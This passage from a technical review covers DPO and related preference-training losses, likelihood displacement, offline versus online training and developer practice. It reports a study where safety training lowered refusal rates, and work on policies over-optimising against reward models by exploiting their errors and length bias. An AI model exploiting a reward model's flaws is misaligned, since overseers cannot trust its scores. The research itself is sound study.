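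For example, suppose the token vectors are (−2, 1) for "no", (−3, 1) for "never" and (2, 1) for "yes". The difference between "no" and "never" is (1, 0). Moving the hidden representation by 1 in that direction changes the three tokens' scores by −2, −3 and +2. Starting probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% become 13%, 0.3% and 86%. The odds of "no" over "never" have risen from 17 to 46, so the DPO loss has fallen, but "yes" is now the most likely answer. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "no" up and "never" down, so the preferred token becomes less probable only if the change in the hidden representation outweighs this.

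For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations at every position in the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - H_w\cdot H_w$$

If H_w is (3, 1) and H_l is (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7, and the theory predicts a large fall in the preferred answer's probability. If H_l is (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10, and the preferred answer should do better. In current models, most representations have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score.

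To test the measure, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five groups of 512 pairs from across the range, and trained separate models on each group with DPO. For every model, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which *Smaug* had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall. The *Smaug* account could still hold for mathematics or code, where the two answers can be nearly identical, because this test used a general chat dataset, where they seldom are.

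### Pushing down an improbable answer

Ren and Sutherland propose another cause, the squeezing effect. In a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, a training step that lowers one token's probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The most probable token's score therefore rises most, which can reduce the probability of all the rest.

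Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. The table shows the effect of one large step (of size 1) that pushes down either the least or the most probable token.

| Token | Before | After pushing down the 1% token | After pushing down the 70% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Second | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| Third | 9% | 6% | 11% |
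| Fourth | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

If the second token begins the best answer, pushing down the fourth makes that answer less likely, even though the step did not target it. Pushing down the favourite makes the best answer more likely. Off-policy data make the harmful case more common, because answers that another model or a person wrote are often improbable under the policy.

The calculation includes only the push against the rejected answer. At the first token where two answers differ, DPO's upward and downward pushes act on the same probabilities, and their effects on all other tokens cancel. The squeeze can therefore appear only after the answers diverge, where tokens in the rejected answer no longer have a counterpart in the same context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than their single-token analysis.

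Their logs do show the predicted sharpening. They summed the log-probabilities of the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred answers. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO, while the answers in the data all became less probable. The model was concentrating probability on its top-ranked tokens, whether or not people had preferred them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, links this to models that repeat the same phrases after preference training.

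As a remedy, the analysis suggests fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more probable, so lowering their probability later takes less probability away from other answers. Before DPO, the model with the extra fine-tuning was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%.

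Some later papers use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. Keeping them separate is clearer, because displacement is a measurable fall in the preferred answer's probability and squeezing is one explanation for it. The displacement in the single-token experiments had another cause, since both answers had the same context.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

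Displacement matters most when the answers that gain probability are dangerous. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. They trained on 85% of the prompts with ordinary DPO and kept the rest for testing.

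The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drops did not come from a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as "no" against "never" did, and it made refusals in general less probable. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal caused the same problem. Breaking the ties at random instead of with the reward model led to similar results, so the reward model's choices were not the cause. The models had also written both answers themselves, so stale data and improbable rejected answers cannot easily explain the result.

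The team then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one harmful answer. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers prevented the fall on the full dataset, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO also worked as intended on a different set of human-labelled answers from many models.

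The experiment used two fairly small models and a narrow dataset, so the drop may not be as large with a normal mixture of training data. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general chat models, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in such models.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning

Whether displacement harms a model's answers is clearer to test in mathematics, because a program can check them. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to each problem. Solutions with a correct final answer went into the preferred group, and the rest went into the rejected group. The team added the dataset's human-written solution to the preferred group so that every problem had a correct one. They formed ten pairs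 per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.

Their loss adds to DPO the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that ORPO also uses, averaged over the preferred solution's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The added term increases the loss when that solution becomes less probable. The team tried four values of α from 0.25 to 2 and used 1, with β at 0.1. After each round, the updated model generated new solutions to the same problems and was both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

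They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one solution per question.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
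| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On GSM8K, adding the NLL term to DPO raised first-round accuracy by 11.3 points, to 73.1%. Imitation alone also scored well below the combination. Fine-tuning before DPO did not make up for leaving out the term, as plain DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The combined method reached 73.1% again when it started from that fine-tuned model.

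The later gains came partly from fresh solutions. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. When the final model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, it scored 88.7%, compared with 70.7% for the original model with the same method.

The GSM8K training logs are consistent with the accuracy scores. The log-probability of preferred solutions fell under plain DPO, especially after supervised fine-tuning, but rose with the NLL term. The gap between preferred and rejected solutions kept growing in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of rejected solutions almost as much as that of preferred ones, the side effect that had led Hong and colleagues to design ORPO.

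These results are good evidence that the NLL term improves reasoning accuracy when the rest of the first round is unchanged. They also show that stale data cannot fully explain DPO's problems, because the first-round pairs came largely from the model about to be trained on them and became off-policy only as that model changed.

The evidence that displacement itself caused the low accuracy is weaker. On ARC and MATH, plain DPO left the preferred solutions' log-probabilities almost unchanged or slightly higher, but on MATH it scored 5.3 points below the combined loss. Besides preventing a fall in these log-probabilities, the NLL term trains the model to imitate correct solutions. On MATH, imitation alone reached 16.8%, only 0.9 points below the first round of the combined method.

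The study is also only indirect evidence about preference modelling, because Pang and colleagues measured whether final answers were correct, not whether the model agreed with people's judgements on unseen pairs. They also leave open whether the NLL term is necessary when the pairs come from other models, and whether it helps with general instructions that have no single correct answer.

Plain DPO can improve a model's performance at mathematics. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also paired a model's own correct and incorrect solutions, but used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Offline DPO raised its score on Math500, a sample of MATH problems, from 47.4% to 53.7%.

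### When a fall does harm

A single long answer has such a low probability that the model will almost never write it word for word, before or after training. A fall in that probability therefore matters only as evidence of what has happened to similar answers and which answers have become more probable instead. The fall may be harmless when a user asks for a holiday plan, because thousands of other plans may be as good as the preferred one. It is more likely to be harmful when the preferred answer is a correct proof, since most alternatives are wrong, or a refusal of a dangerous request, since the main alternative is to comply.

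The probability of the preferred answer may even need to fall if that answer is poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports experimental evidence that a model can improve by training on pairs where even the preferred answer is weak, because it learns from the difference between the two answers. An NLL term would here teach the model to imitate the weak answer.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC-HF, at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models that gave the preferred answers in the validation data a higher probability did not reliably have better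 win rates, and neither did models with a larger gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers.

A curve fit the relationship between probability and win rate better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about 25%. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but an improvement this large suggests that win rate peaks at an intermediate probability. Models that gave preferred answers a higher probability tended to recall facts better, while slightly lower probabilities were associated with more varied answers and better results on new prompts. All these comparisons relied on a reward model, so they may partly reflect its biases.

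Shi and colleagues also identified two signs that the probability of preferred answers has fallen too far. The first is a drop in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Entropy rises at first, as the preferred tokens become less dominant and the probabilities even out. If it then starts to fall, other tokens have become more probable than the preferred ones and probability is concentrating on them, which resembles the sharpening that Ren and Sutherland recorded. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which means the model picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer. Developers can monitor both signs during training without asking anyone to judge new answers.

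### What rejected answers contribute, and how to limit the damage

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether it would be better to leave rejected answers out, given the trouble that pushing them down causes. They separated DPO's updates into a part that makes preferred answers more probable and a part that makes rejected ones less probable. They recorded the fully trained model's replies to held-out prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part moved the model towards those replies.

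For prompts like those in the training data, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final replies. For prompts from a different dataset, the preferred answers contributed more early in training, but later the rejected answers moved the model towards its final replies while the preferred ones moved it away. Win rates fell when the team removed either the rejected answers early in training or the preferred answers late, so both were useful even when they moved the model away from its final replies. The effect of a single update, which the squeezing analysis describes, is therefore a poor guide to what rejected answers do over a whole run.

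Wang and colleagues used this to design a schedule that starts with only the preferred answers and gradually shifts to only the rejected ones. This schedule had a higher average win rate than ordinary DPO on Pythia 2.8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3 8B, over three runs each. The win rates are stronger evidence of improvement than movement towards the final replies, since those replies could be bad.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue instead that DPO gives rejected answers too much weight. If the rejected answer is a thousand times less probable than the preferred one, the loss is a thousand times more sensitive to a small absolute change in the rejected answer's probability than to the same change in the preferred answer's. However, training works through log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to both answers' log-probabilities,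 so the imbalance depends on which scale is used.

Ma and colleagues' modified loss, Balanced-DPO, shifts weight towards the preferred answer as that answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. On a safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it reached a safety rate of 86.2%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, and its helpfulness score also improved. On HH-RLHF, the safety rate rose from 78.3% to 81.9%. The loss also roughly halves the effective β, which could explain some of the gain. They did not have the budget to test larger models or more datasets.

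Other remedies act directly on the preferred answer. *Smaug* introduced DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Unlike the NLL term, the penalty disappears once the answer returns to that probability. Bielik's developers adopted the method, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as most useful when the two answers are nearly the same.

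In Li's comparison of 20 losses, DPO-Positive scored 53.6% on GSM8K, against 49.8% for DPO. Only ORPO scored higher. The two best results therefore came from losses that help keep the preferred answer probable, although neither lead was significant. Cal-DPO, which is designed to stop the implicit reward of preferred answers from falling, scored 52.2%, but its training was unstable.

To keep preferred answers from becoming less probable, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight on the rejected answer's implicit reward by an adjustable amount. They prove, and confirm in experiments, that this raises the probability of preferred answers but narrows the gap between preferred and rejected ones. The resulting models still did better than DPO models on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, and in direct comparisons of their answers, so choosing between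 the methods by the size of the gap alone would have favoured the weaker models.

Most of this work concerns DPO and closely related losses. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO causes displacement in the same way, though KTO's inventors found that desirable answers lose probability when the learning rate is too high.

Models can still lose ability even when preferred answers do not become less probable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and includes an imitation term for the preferred answers. The preferred answers' implicit reward stayed almost flat during training, yet the models got worse at tasks outside the training target. The study did not run the same training without the imitation term, so it is unclear how much worse the decline would have been.

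## Controlled comparisons of offline and online training

Many of the failures described so far involve answers outside the fixed dataset. Online training might avoid these failures by collecting new answers as the policy changes. Six studies from 2024 and 2025 compared offline and online training directly, with policies of up to 34 billion parameters. All tested DPO or IPO rather than KTO. Online training usually did better, but its lead ranged from less than one point to about thirty, partly because the studies held different things fixed.

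### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should start from the same model and use the same human judgements. If the online method's reward model was also trained on other data, the online policy gets information that the offline policy lacks.

Tuning matters because PPO has more settings to get wrong than DPO. The final judge should be independent of the reward model used in training, since a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

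To compare offline and online training, researchers match the number of updates or how far the policies have moved from the reference model. They match compute least often, because online runs need more of it.

### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which trains in rounds and collects new answers before each round.

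Much of the work went into PPO's settings. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on dialogue and Code Llama 34B on the APPS programming problems. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems the model solved within five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
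| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, also with normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| PPO, also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| PPO, also with a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On code, PPO did much worse than iterative DPO at first, but much better once its settings had been tuned. The largest improvement came from normalising the advantages, which measure how much better each token turned out than the value model had estimated. The last change was to let the reference model slowly follow the policy. Tuning mattered much less on dialogue, where even the first PPO run scored higher than either form of DPO. The difference on dialogue was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers, with PPO winning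 42% of comparisons, DPO winning 30% and the rest tied.

For DPO, Xu and colleagues varied the training data instead of the settings. On a safety dataset, models trained from the same starting model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time with PPO and 55.4% with DPO. The starting model had been trained on a different dataset, so the preference pairs contained answers unlike those it had learned from. DPO's safety rate rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the preference data, and to 95.8% when they also removed pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. Better data therefore closed the safety gap, but DPO's answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

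On CodeContests, a harder programming test, Code Llama 34B produced meaningless fragments and solved no problems after one pass of DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%. The feedback in both programming tests came from running the code, so these results concern learning from nearly perfect labels rather than from human preferences.

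Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a broader set of tests. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 examples from each. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
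|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. DPO's own score varied by 6.3 points depending on the dataset. The method of computing the labels also mattered as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback rates each answer on several qualities and gives it an overall score. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain equal to PPO's average lead.

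PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from one dataset. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered both models' safety scores, DPO's to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point.

### Over-optimisation

The result of a comparison can depend on when training stops, because both offline and online training can improve a model and then make it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in RLHF. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, the study used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the training data for a second, imperfect reward model. It then optimised a policy against the imperfect model and tracked the policy's score from the gold-standard model. Optimising too far can lower that score, because the policy increasingly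 exploits the imperfect model's errors.

A policy trained with DPO can still follow errors in its implicit reward, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. The models were trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

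The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs with a low β often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even a single pass through the data can be too much.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference at a given β and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The two larger models did much better. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

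A curve from the RLHF work also fits these results:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are fitted constants. If R is the gain over the starting model, the curve implies that a policy with four times the KL divergence of the best one has about 61% of the best policy's gain, and a policy with 7.4 times as much has none. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this curve, so the evidence supports the rise and fall in R more strongly than this exact formula.

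The decline did not show up in the usual training statistics, since neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size. Answer length explains part of the problem, because weaker models rely more on it, but penalising long answers did not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the effect to how little the loss constrains answers outside the dataset.

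### The same loss with old and new answers

DPO and PPO differ in both the source of the answers and the loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the source by using IPO for both online and offline training. As in the work by Gao and colleagues, the study used a large model in place of people. This model, which had 11 billion parameters, labelled the pairs in four datasets and later judged the trained policies.

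The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The online policies trained on new answers they generated themselves, and a preference model trained on the same pairs labelled those answers. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Offline training had more chances to succeed, because the team pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths but used only one online setting. Earlier work had tuned that setting on the summarisation task.

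They then tested several explanations for the gap, including that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this one, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling the pairs gives the policy the same answers and labels, but no longer at the stage of training when it would have generated those answers.

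The shuffled pairs did little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers only needed to be roughly up to date.

The quality of the answers in the offline datasets does not seem to explain why offline training did worse, either. Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model even when both answers in every pair came from a finished online policy, whose answers were much better. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

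Differences in ranking ability could not explain the gap either. Offline policies reached an implicit reward accuracy of 60% to 70% on the dataset's pairs, while online policies stayed just below 50% and still wrote better answers. An online policy's training pairs change as its answers change, so it never has to learn to rank one fixed set well.

The gap also remained on most datasets when the team replaced IPO with training the policy to imitate the better of two answers. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

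The evidence is weakest against the first explanation, a wider range of answers. Training on the shuffled pairs matched online training when it used the imitation loss, and with IPO it came much closer as the policies got larger, on two of the three datasets tested. The range of answers might therefore explain more of the gap in today's much larger models than it did at 770 million parameters.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined when it helps to train on a model's own new answers. They also studied the effect of making bad answers less likely, which DPO and PPO do but plain imitation does not. In their simplest language task, the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote. Training on new answers and making bad ones less likely both helped, and DPO on the model's own new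 answers did best, ahead of PPO and offline DPO.

When the reward instead favoured answers of average length, which the starting model already wrote, all the methods did about equally well. Offline training may therefore be enough when good answers are already common and the policy needs to change only a little.

More realistic tests supported both findings. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained to reflect human preferences, training on more recently generated answers led to higher rewards. On UltraFeedback, offline DPO improved Mistral 7B much more than training it to imitate the preferred answers did.

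### How often to collect new answers

Online DPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to answers from the current policy. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy is trained for one step on that pair. Semi-online DPO generates answers with a separate copy of the model that is updated only every few steps, so many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

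Lanchantin and colleagues compared different update intervals, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the mathematics pairs, they used a program to sort solutions into correct and incorrect. For general instructions, they used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst answers. They trained separate models for the two tasks. They also tested GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of several answers to the same prompt.

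| Training | Answers from | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | starting model | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | copy updated every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
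| Online DPO | current policy | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | current policy | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline model trained on answers from its own starting model, which is a stronger baseline than DPO on other models' answers. Online DPO still beat it by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. In instruction following, updating it every 10 steps did nearly as well on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard, and updating it every 100 steps made training unstable.

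The 30-point gap probably overstates the benefit of staying on-policy. The instruction models trained on only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. An offline run reuses the same 1,000 pairs on every pass, while an online run gets new pairs.

The reward model had also been trained on other preference data, and the online run could query it far more often. Some of the improvement may come from exploiting the reward model's bias towards long answers, which the team tried to limit by correcting for length when choosing the final checkpoint. These objections apply less to the mathematics result, because its training set was much larger and a program checked the answers.

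### Sampling or the loss?

These results suggest that collecting new answers matters more than the choice between DPO and a reinforcement learning loss. Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on both mathematics tests in the table. On the instruction-following tests, online DPO scored 8 points higher on AlpacaEval, but GRPO scored 4 points higher on Arena-Hard.

Changes to the DPO loss made little difference either. Lanchantin and colleagues tried training on every pairing of correct and incorrect solutions, and combining the DPO loss with GRPO. Neither clearly helped. Adding an NLL term didn't clearly help either, although it had raised accuracy substantially in the offline experiments by Pang and colleagues. The log-probabilities of preferred answers did not fall much in the online runs, so there was less for the term to correct.

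The loss still matters in some settings. Tajwar and colleagues found that imitation moved a policy towards rare answers more slowly when the training did not also make bad answers less likely. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, PPO beat iterative DPO by a wide margin even though both learned from test results. Iterative DPO collected new answers only between rounds, which may explain part of the difference. PPO was also carefully tuned.

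Lanchantin and colleagues reported frequent, sudden failures when training with online DPO, which they reduced by changing an optimiser setting. In mathematics, answers could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed.

### Is judging easier than writing?

New answers do not obviously help when the reward model was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that new answers cannot add information about what people prefer, because their labels come from a model trained on the original judgements. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds it.

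In their experiments, online DPO nonetheless did better than offline DPO. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the same human judgements for offline DPO and for an explicit reward model. For the online version, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post. They used the reward model to pick the best and worst, then trained with DPO on these pairs, with the same settings and number of updates as the offline version. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less human data.

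"Online" here means a single new batch of answers from the model about to be trained, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Together, the two studies suggest that a model improves when it trains on its own answers instead of answers from people or other models, and improves further when it generates new ones as it changes during training.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that online training's advantage comes from tasks where judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a judge only has to learn that routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, but a policy has to learn the right direction at every point. A limited dataset may be enough to teach the simple rule but not the whole policy. Online training then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches among all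 policies.

Two results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely improved the win rate, so the benefit of online training did not come just from more examples.

If this account is right, the gap should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing easier. Online training then added at most about 1 point. Next, they scored full summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a human reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it out. Online training gave no improvement here, although a second pass of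 offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

Other explanations make the same predictions. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the word-overlap test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful labels. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough human data, but the experiments showed no sign of this at the dataset sizes tested.

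Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately than implicit rewards, and they attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning to generate responses. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle test is evidence against this explanation, because a DPO model learned to judge routes almost perfectly without learning to produce any.

### Performance on other tasks

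Few of these experiments test whether online training generalises better. Tang and colleagues evaluated their policies only on training prompts, so their results concern the quality of new answers to those prompts.

The benchmarks in the study by Ivison and colleagues are a better test, because most of the preference data had little to do with them. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding, and the average across the five datasets was 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. On truthfulness, the starting model scored 56.6, and the average was 62.4 after DPO and 59.9 after PPO. PPO therefore preserved coding ability better than DPO, but did not do better on every task outside the training data.

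Lanchantin and colleagues tested models on the task they had not been trained on. All the trained models in this table used online DPO, and GPT-4o judged the instruction tests, so the AlpacaEval scores are not comparable with those above.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Instructions only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
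| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training slightly improved general instruction following, perhaps because the instruction tests include some mathematics and code. Instruction training lowered the mathematics score by 12 points, and when it followed mathematics training, it erased the earlier gains. Training on fresh answers to one kind of prompt therefore does not protect a model's other abilities. The test included no offline model, so it is unknown whether offline DPO would have done more or less damage.

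Online training also has trouble with problems that the model cannot yet solve. If all of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, there is no correct one to prefer, so Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. A person or a stronger model can supply a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 survey describes this as a strength of off-policy learning, which can show a model behaviour that it would not reliably produce by itself.

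## What the developers of released models do

Many developers still use offline DPO, although online training does better in most controlled comparisons. Lambert says this is because DPO is simple enough for a team to test changes to its data quickly, and because the data often matter far more than the algorithm. Early adopters used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, but several recent developers use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

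### Zephyr, Llama 3 and Tulu 3

Hugging Face released Zephyr, the first popular DPO model, in October 2023. The company fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then ran DPO, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, which contains other models' answers rated by GPT-4.

Meta used DPO on a much larger scale for Llama 3 (2024), whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It ran six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO, mainly using preference data from the best models of recent rounds. Meta had tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and scored higher, especially on tests of instruction following. It left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss, because they appear in both answers and DPO would push their probability up and down at once. It also added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2.

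For Tulu 3, released later that year, the Allen Institute for AI added a stage of reinforcement learning after DPO. Lambert says the team fine-tuned the model on about a million examples, ran DPO on pairs that included the model's own answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DPO made the model much better at chat and somewhat better at other skills. The final stage improved core skills such as mathematics.

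Tulu 3 also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio h by its length:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h(x,y_l)\right)$$

The institute has kept this loss for its later models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists a β of 5, compared with the usual 0.1. For two answers of 200 tokens, this has the same effect as a β of 0.025 in ordinary DPO. For two reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, the equivalent is 0.0005, so the total probability of a long answer can move much further before the loss flattens.

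### Pairs without a judge

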